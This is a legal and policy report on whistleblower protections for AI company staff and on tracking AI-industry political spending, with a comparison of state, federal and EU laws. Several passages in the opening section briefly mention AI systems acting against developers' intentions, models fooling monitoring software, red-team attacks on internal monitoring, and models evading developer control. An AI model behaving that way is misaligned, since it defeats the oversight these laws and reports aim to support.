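# Whistleblower protections and political-donation tracking as tools for scrutinising AI companies

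## What outsiders cannot see at AI companies, and two ways to learn it

Whistleblower protections forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. Political-donation tracking means following money from companies and rich individuals to election campaigns and advocacy groups, mostly through records that donors or recipients must file. Both are much older than the AI industry. They are relevant to it because the companies that build the most capable AI systems know a good deal about the safety of those systems, and about their own efforts to shape the law, that regulators, journalists and voters do not.

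### What stays inside the company

When a product is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it, reporters write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an AI system used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. Governments cannot reliably find out which of these systems exist, what they can do, how staff use them, whether the company follows its stated safety procedures, or what troubling behaviour has turned up. Governments get more information from older hazardous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing.

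Leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts. Kwon and Casper add that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about internal models, including how long they work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool the software that monitors it.

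Companies publish some test results, usually in a document that accompanies a new model, but how much they publish varies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them. Those scores date from 2024, and several governments have since begun to require more openness. But the two American state laws that Kwon and Casper examined require companies to give the regulator summaries of their internal risk assessments without the underlying test data, and the regulator has no independent way to check the summaries.

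Incidents are even harder for outsiders to see. Criminologists call crimes that never reach the official record the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, borrows the term for AI incidents. The public record holds only the incidents that a developer found and then decided to publish, and developers can miss some. The paper notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents, and OpenAI has said that reviewing its logs of what its AI agents did will take months. Some incidents are therefore probably unknown to everyone at the company, and no whistleblower can report those. Reporting duties cover only part of the rest. Nearly every incident in the paper appears to fall outside the definition of a reportable incident in SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for AI developers, though the paper says that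 confirming this would take a proper legal analysis.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for managing severe risks from its models. Under a typical rule, the company will tighten its security and monitoring if tests show that a model could give novices real help with making a biological weapon. Outsiders can read the rule, but they cannot see whether staff ran the tests properly, who judged the result, or whether a launch date influenced the judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist. It also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

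Charnock and colleagues describe one exception, in which David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of check depends on the company's consent.

Much political spending eventually appears in some record, but the record usually doesn't show who proposed a donation, who approved it, what the company hoped to get, or whether an executive who gives in their own name is also acting for the firm. Safety testing can't reveal these things because they aren't facts about a model.

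Companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about computing resources can reveal a company's research strategy, and that a full description of safeguards would help people get around them. They also worry that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence, but concede that companies would still have a reputational motive for silence, because regulators may dislike what they find. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassment.

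### The first tool: people who work there

This difficulty is one reason lawyers became interested in whistleblowing at technology companies well before the current laws. Katyal (2019) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*UCLA Law Review*) that trade secrecy keeps courts and the public from examining many algorithms, that legislators have been slow to respond, and that protecting employees who speak up could correct some of the imbalance.

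A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone who could act on it. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company released a model without finishing the tests its own safety framework requires. She could report this through an internal channel, such as the compliance office or the board, or through an external channel, such as a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. Either way, she would be a whistleblower, and a fairly typical one, since at least 90% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) were employees of the organisation at fault.

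Retaliation is the punishment she might fear for making the report, such as dismissal, demotion, or the loss of pay or company shares. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, such as an accountant telling the securities regulator that her firm has falsified its accounts. The engineer may not have this protection, even if her report is accurate. Bommasani and colleagues observe that existing protections in many sectors concentrate on violations of the law, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken the law.

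Contracts can add to the risk. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Suppose the engineer resigns and signs one in return for severance pay. If she later tells a reporter that the testing was careless, she may have to return the money or defend a lawsuit, even if she reveals no secrets. Such terms were central to the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

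Whether she has legal protection may also depend on how much computing power her employer uses to train its models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A start-up that only pays for access to another company's chatbot is not a frontier developer.

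### The second tool: records

The other approach needs no cooperation from insiders. It uses the records that companies, donors and campaigns must file and the information they choose to publish. In principle, anyone with enough patience can do it.

An AI company that wants to defeat a bill in Congress can send lobbyists to talk to legislators. Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists, file periodic reports with Congress. Such a report might show that the company spent about $400,000 in three months and that its lobbyists contacted the Senate about AI legislation, but it will not show what they said.

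The company can also put money into elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign-finance reporting and publishes the reports. Its guide *Political Action Committees (PACs)* describes super PACs as committees that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees to pay for independent political activity. They may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future is a super PAC with backers in the AI industry. Super PACs must report their donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, and anyone can read the reports on the FEC's website.

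Super PACs spend mainly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines these as spending on messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identified candidate, without coordination with any candidate, campaign or party. A television advertisement urging voters to reject a particular senator counts if her opponent's campaign was not involved. If that campaign helped plan it, the advertisement is treated as a contribution to the campaign, and legal limits apply.

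Donors can also fund political work less visibly through a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, which usually need not name its donors publicly. Such an organisation might publish papers on AI policy for most of the year and then run election advertisements in the autumn. Campaigning must not be its primary activity, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, critics have faulted the tax authority for not explaining how it measures this. The organisation lists large donors on its tax return, but their identifying details are withheld from the public. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests that this relative anonymity may be one reason such groups play a growing part in campaigns. If a 501(c)(4) organisation gives to a super PAC,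 the super PAC reports the organisation as its donor, so the people who funded the organisation may stay unknown even when every filing is in order.

### Four questions to ask of either tool

Bommasani and colleagues favour disclosure that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable", and they warn that transparency alone often does not produce accountability. These two points suggest four questions.

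1. Does the information exist in a form that someone can pass on? A test report does, and so does a bank transfer. An unspoken understanding that nobody should ask about a failed test hardly does.
2. Can it reach a recipient who could use it? An engineer may have the test report on her laptop and know of no safe person to send it to. A campaign-finance filing reaches everybody, although it may appear only after the election.
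3. Can the recipient verify it? Regulators and reporters need something to compare a claim with, such as a second witness, a document or a bank record.
4. Does anything follow? An agency may lack the power to act on what it learns, and voters who read about a donation may not care.

Public records are generally easy to get and fairly easy to check, but they contain only the information the form requires. Insiders may know far more, but they have much greater trouble disclosing it safely and proving it. Kwon and Casper also point out that before employees can decide whether to risk reporting a problem, they have to recognise that something is wrong and understand that a regulator would care.

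Donation records and whistleblowers can fill some of each other's gaps. Suppose a filing lists a $2 million gift from an AI company to a super PAC on 3 March, and a few weeks later the super PAC buys advertisements against a legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. A reader of the filing knows the amount and date but can only guess that the bill was the motive. The guess may be wrong, since the company could have objected to the legislator's votes on tax. An employee who was in the meeting about the gift may know that the bill was the reason, but have only her memory as evidence. The filing can confirm the amount and date she gives, which makes the rest of her account somewhat more believable. It does not prove the motive, so a careful reporter would still want an email or a second witness from the meeting.

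The combination works less well for safety. Super PACs must publicly report the donations they receive, but a company can skip a safety test without leaving any public record. The nearest substitute is usually the company's own published safety framework, which readers can at least compare with the employee's account.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well these tools work varies widely in strength. Statutes and pending bills come first because they determine which reports are protected, though they do not show whether any employee has dared to make one. Company policies follow, with the same weakness, and the company can usually rewrite them. After those come the cases of individual AI employees who spoke out, which show what happened to those people but reveal very little about colleagues who saw the same things and kept quiet. Since such cases are few, studies of whistleblowers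 in other industries come next. They cover more people, but applying them here assumes that an AI company resembles a bank or a hospital.

On the political side, the report starts with public filings. It then covers experiments and other research on whether donations change what legislators do and, separately, whether voters respond when they learn who paid. It ends with how outside groups compare a company's public claims with its filings, published policies and earlier statements.

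## Laws in force that protect AI staff who report dangers

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI staff, although the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create one. AI staff there rely on state laws and federal securities law, while those in Europe rely on national laws that implement an EU directive. These laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom, how sure they must be, and what a court can do if the employer retaliates.

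Suppose a freelance safety tester at a large AI company finds a flaw in a model and reasonably believes that it could kill 30 people. The company has broken no statute by leaving the flaw unfixed. She tells only her manager, and two weeks later the company cancels her contract because of what she said. She would probably have a good case in New York, but probably none under either of California's main whistleblower laws for AI staff.

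### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the employer broke the law, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake. If she wins in court, she can recover her lawyers' fees, and the employer may have to pay her a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation in addition to other remedies.

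The tester told an acceptable person, since her manager has authority over her. But section 1102.5 protects employees, and she is a contractor. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis of California's rules, suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. A tester who came through a staffing agency might find it easier to qualify, because section 1102.5 counts a "client employer" (roughly, a business that gets workers from a labour contractor) as an employer. Even if either argument succeeded, the section would not protect the tester's report, because it covers only breaches of the law and there was none.

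Section 1102.5 also has an exception under which it does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company might therefore argue that a report went too far by describing its training methods. The whistleblower sections of SB 53, California's AI transparency law, contain no such exception.

### What SB 53 added

Those sections, numbered 1107 to 1107.2 in the Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. Their main novelty is that they let some employees report a danger even if no law has been broken.

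The danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. In AGORA's copy of the law, the whistleblower sections apply this definition to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so an employee could also report a danger from a model below the 10^26 threshold.

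This protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to harm. A researcher who tests whether a model can help make a bioweapon plainly qualifies, and an accountant normally does not. The Institute for Law & AI finds the cases in between hard to settle, and a court may have to decide them. Read broadly, the term covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, because unauthorised access that causes only financial loss can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading covers only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

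Any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 itself is protected, because section 1102.5 covers reports of state-law violations and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 does protect those reports, but only when covered employees make them. An accountant outside that group would therefore be protected if she reported that her company had failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within the required 15 days, but not if she reported that a model it could lawfully sell could kill 60 people.

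The law also helps the engineer in the previous section, whose company skipped some of its own safety tests. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must now comply with the safety framework it publishes. If her company is that large, skipping the tests breaks state law, and she may report it whatever her job is. The Institute for Law & AI considers it SB 53's major success that staff can now report more kinds of breaches.

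Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a contract, such as a non-disparagement agreement, to stop her. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect reports to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

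Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and on any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it must not share a report with any of them accused in it.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who wrote an anonymous report under SB 53, especially if few people are allowed to use the reporting channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. A covered employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she can claim protection from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If a company identified and dismissed someone whose worry was sincere but poorly supported, she could have no claim under SB 53 even though she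 had followed the procedure correctly.

If a covered employee sues, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. An email in which her manager complains about the report might be enough. The developer then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without her report. It might do so with records showing that it had already decided to close her whole team. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to get her job back, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

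A large frontier developer can be fined far more for breaking transparency rules than for retaliating against a whistleblower. If it ignores its own framework or breaks certain other transparency rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. SB 53 sets no penalty of its own for retaliation, and the penalty in section 1102.5 is capped at $10,000. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the fine will not deter such companies, though it accepts that damages from a lawsuit might.

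### Objections to California's limits

The Institute for Law & AI objects most strongly to the definition of catastrophic risk. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and employees can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure would harm. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition could exclude a model that causes hundreds of deaths in separate accidents. The list of incidents also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The Institute expects some employees to keep quiet because they cannot tell whether they qualify for protection.

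The legislature gave some of its reasons in the findings at the start of SB 53. It wanted to warn policymakers and the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and it accepted that those companies might need further legislation later. This is a reasonable argument for sparing start-ups from writing regular risk reports, but a much less convincing one for limiting what a frontier developer's staff may report, since it is little burden for a company not to punish someone who warns it about 30 deaths. A defender of the high threshold could answer that it keeps ordinary disagreements about product safety out of court.

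The restriction to covered employees is easier to justify. Even the Institute for Law & AI sees an advantage in it, because people whose job is to manage these risks will tend to make better-informed reports. But the findings include no reason for leaving out contractors, whom AI companies often rely on for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection either.

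Retaliation against family members is a real concern in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI, but the Institute's criticism that the law does not protect them seems too broad. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a relative made a report that the section protects. However, an employee whose relative used SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law remains unprotected.

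A more serious problem is that even if an employee keeps her job, the danger she reported could go unaddressed. The Institute for Law & AI finds that if a covered employee convinced the Attorney General that a model was catastrophically dangerous, but the company had broken no law, the Attorney General would have no clear mandate to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make them act differently, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

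Outsiders might not find out about a covered employee's report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. The legislature worried that they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. The Attorney General may share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

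### Which companies count, and whether anyone has sued

On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. That count is out of date and probably too low. Other companies may have begun large enough training runs since then, and a developer with little revenue of its own counts as large if its affiliates bring the total above $500 million. Illinois Senate Democrats evidently expect their state's new law, which uses the same thresholds, to cover Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Their 2026 press release, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, describes the large developers under the law as companies behind models "such as ChatGPT and Claude".

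California has no official register of the developers SB 53 covers. The law does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Google, for instance, easily passes the revenue test, but its status also depends on the size of its training runs. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions that determine coverage by January 2027 and, in doing so, to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them. Starting in 2027, Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with the state.

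Employees face the same uncertainty, although a frontier developer must notify its covered employees of their rights. It can post a notice at work or send each covered employee a notice every year. If it sends individual notices, the list of recipients will show whom the company considers covered.

There is little evidence so far about how SB 53 works in practice. Neither the Institute for Law & AI nor Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of three state laws, mentions a retaliation claim under it. Someone may still have brought one, particularly since employers can settle such disputes privately. From January 2027 the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals for the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Those totals should show roughly how many people used the external channel, but need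 not show how many suffered retaliation.

### New York

New York's main protection is section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to every industry and is broader than California's rules in most respects. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* also covers independent contractors who work for the business and are not employers themselves. Covered workers may report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths, and telling a supervisor is enough to qualify for protection.

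The tester therefore has a good case if New York law applies to her. Thirty deaths would be a substantial danger, and the danger would be specific if she can explain the flaw and how it could kill people. She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. The court could restore her position, award lost pay, impose a penalty of up to $10,000, and add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. However, it may order her to pay the company's legal fees if her claim has no basis in law or fact. The company also has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and section 740 does not require it to prove this to the high standard that SB 53 sets.

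Before going to a regulator, she would normally have to give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She could skip this step if, for example, the danger was imminent and serious, or she reasonably believed her supervisor would destroy the evidence. Section 740 expressly allows reports to members of Congress and state legislators, which SB 53 does not, but doesn't provide for reports to newspapers.

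The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers, contains no whistleblower protections. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill originally included some, but an amendment removed them. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

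Section 740 already protects most of the people whom a special AI provision would cover, so the lack of one matters less than it might seem. Once the RAISE Act creates new duties for developers, staff will also be able to report a breach of those duties under section 740 without having to show that anyone is in danger. However, AI staff in New York have no legal right to an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach the board.

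### Illinois

Illinois also has a broad general whistleblower law, which *Public Act 103-0867* rewrote with effect from January 2025. To be protected, an employee now needs only a good-faith belief that her employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may report this to a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member.

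The Act covers contract workers unless all three of these conditions hold: the company does not control how they work, they work outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and they have an independently established trade or business. The tester probably has protection if she works in the company's offices under her manager's direction, but probably not if she runs her own testing business from home and decides how to test.

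When the Act does apply, she can sue for reinstatement, back pay, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a further $10,000 penalty, payable to her. The state's Attorney General can also investigate and sue the company. The company has a defence only if it acted "solely" on grounds unrelated to her report, so it should still be liable if the report was one of several motives.

A second law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), will apply from 1 January 2027. It copies most of the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's approach. A more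 useful addition is the independent audit that large frontier developers will have to commission every year from 2028. If an employee says that her company skipped a safety test, officials may be able to check her account against the audit report.

SB 315 omits California's rule on the burden of proof and creates no private right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to cover reports of any violation of the new law. The Whistleblower Act already covers dangers that break no law and sets no minimum number of deaths, so she would rarely need the narrower protection, and the tester would gain nothing from SB 315.

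SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public-records requests any covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. An employee worried about confidentiality might want the legislature to correct this before she files a report.

### Federal securities law

Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors or broken other securities rules. It covers safety concerns only indirectly. For example, a company might be committing securities fraud if it assures investors its model is safe while hiding a deadly flaw.

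Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids hindering anyone from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact. The rule applies to private companies, including AI start-ups, as well as publicly traded ones.

The rule protects employees' ability to contact the SEC, but protection against dismissal comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whose remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act did not protect Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, because its definition of a whistleblower requires a report to the SEC. Somers had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed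 him before he told the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

The tester has no claim under Dodd-Frank. She knows of no securities violation, and she has told only her manager. Somers lost his case because he, too, had reported only within his company. If she had learned that executives were lying to investors about the flaw and had written to the SEC before she lost her contract, her claim would be stronger but still uncertain, because Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation by employers and she is a contractor.

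### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a much wider group. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, along with whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of that Act. Under the Act's timetable, this takes effect on 2 August 2026.

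A person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. She may tell her employer or go straight to the authorities. She may also go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had proper grounds.

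The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Article 87 now extends the Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. During the tool's first eight months, before Article 87 applied, someone who reported such a breach was protected only if the same conduct also broke another EU law on the Directive's list. The Commission has clearer powers than California's agencies because the AI Act allows it to require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

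The Directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but it does not cover a danger just because it is serious. If the tester accepts that the company has broken no law, she has nothing to report under the Directive. But she might reasonably think it has broken one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaving a lethal flaw in place could violate that duty.

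National law may also help, because member states can go further than the Directive. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers contractors and lets them report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken the law.

### Changing the facts of the example

First, if the tester is an employee on the safety team and nothing else changes, her case in Illinois becomes stronger because nobody can dispute that she is an employee. In California she still has no protection, since 30 deaths fall below SB 53's threshold and section 1102.5 requires a breach of the law.

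If she were a contractor again, but the model could evade its developer's control and kill 60 people in a single incident, the danger would meet SB 53's definition. California still would not protect her, because she would not be a covered employee. She would have a claim under SB 53 if she reported that risk as an employee on a frontier developer's safety team. A risk of 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would also be enough, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries together.

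Suppose instead that the flaw could kill 30 people and the company broke the law by not fixing it before release, as its published framework required. She would still have no claim as a contractor in California. If she were an employee of a large frontier developer, she would have a claim under section 1102.5, whatever her job and however few people the flaw could harm. In Europe she could be protected even as a contractor, but only if the company had breached EU law, such as the AI Act.

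Finally, suppose the original facts hold, but she also contacts a journalist and the company cancels her contract because of the article. None of the American laws here clearly protects that disclosure. The Directive might, if the conduct she disclosed breaches EU law and she meets the conditions for going public.

The table's last column gives the result for the original example, in which a contractor tells only her manager about a flaw that breaks no law but could kill 30 people.

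| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Required belief | Main remedies | The tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies; people with authority over them; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit; lawyers' fees; penalty up to $10,000 | No |
| SB 53, sections 1107 to 1107.2 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; people with authority over them; certain covered colleagues | Reasonable cause (good faith to use the anonymous channel) | Lawsuit with a shifted burden of proof; temporary orders; lawyers' fees | No |
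| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific public dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement; lost pay; penalty up to $10,000; punitive damages in some cases | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees and some contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, officers and board members; government agencies | Good faith | Reinstatement; back pay; liquidated damages up to $10,000; $10,000 penalty | Probably |
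| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 315 | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Reasonable cause (good faith to use the anonymous channel) | No private lawsuit under SB 315 itself; the Whistleblower Act may apply | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement; double back pay | No |
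| EU Directive with Article 87 | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Employer; authorities; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds | Compensation and other remedies under national law; employer must justify its action | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach |

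## The proposed federal AI whistleblower law and the dispute over it

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI staff nationwide a kind of protection that only some U.S. states now offer. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a matching bill, H.R. 3460, but neither has become law.

### What staff could report, and to whom

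Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, staff could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. For example, an engineer might report that hundreds of colleagues can copy a model's weights unnoticed. A weak filter that lets users ask for weapons advice would not count, because nobody acquires the system that way.

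Staff could also report an "AI violation", which covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

The federal Act would not protect an employee who reports only a breach of state law. A large developer that ignores its own safety framework violates California's SB 53, but it may not violate any federal law. In that case, the Act would protect the employee only if they reasonably believed the company had also left a serious danger unaddressed.

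The Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job and however much computing power their employer uses. A bank's staff could use it to report a breach of federal lending law by the bank's credit-scoring model. Contractors who work through an agency might find it harder to use, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and an AI company could argue that the agency pays them.

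People could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but would not have to do so first. The list does not include journalists.

The freelance safety tester from the previous section would probably have a good case, because the Act covers contractors, lets her report to her manager and sets no minimum number of deaths. The company's best defence might be that, when she reported the flaw, it had not yet failed to respond to it.

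That defence shows a weakness in the drafting. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. The sponsors probably intended this, but the text protects information about a company's *failure to respond* to the danger. A judge who read the text strictly could leave an employee unprotected if she warned her manager the same day she discovered a flaw, because the company would hardly have had time to respond.

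### From a complaint to a court

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill's procedures, including a burden of proof much like the one in SB 53, come from a whistleblower law for the aviation industry.

A worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

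A whistleblower would probably have only 90 days to file the initial complaint, as under the aviation law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but in the bill's text that limit applies only to the lawsuit.

Under the bill, a worker who wins her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months would lose $450,000 in pay, so she would receive $900,000 plus interest. The bill does not mention company shares, which can be worth more than a salary at a successful AI company, though a court could order "any other appropriate remedy".

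No contract may waive these rights, and an employer may not force a worker into private arbitration before she seeks relief. A worker who signed a severance agreement promising never to contact Congress about the company could still claim protection for doing so. The Act doesn't protect reports to the press, so she could not claim the same protection for breaking a promise not to criticise the company there.

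Like SB 53's whistleblower rules, the Act gives no agency any new power over the danger that an employee reports.

### Eighteen months in the Senate

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. Twenty-two advocacy groups wrote to the labour committee's chairman in support of the bill in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, still showed no action after the referral.

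In June 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee. He and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December.

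In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking one another's bills this way in the last week before the election break. Legal 500 reports Grassley's attempt without naming an objector or giving the result, but it still described the bill as pending on 5 November. There is no sign of a vote since then.

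The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority in the new Senate at 56 to 44, four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill. The support of Republicans such as Grassley would therefore still matter.

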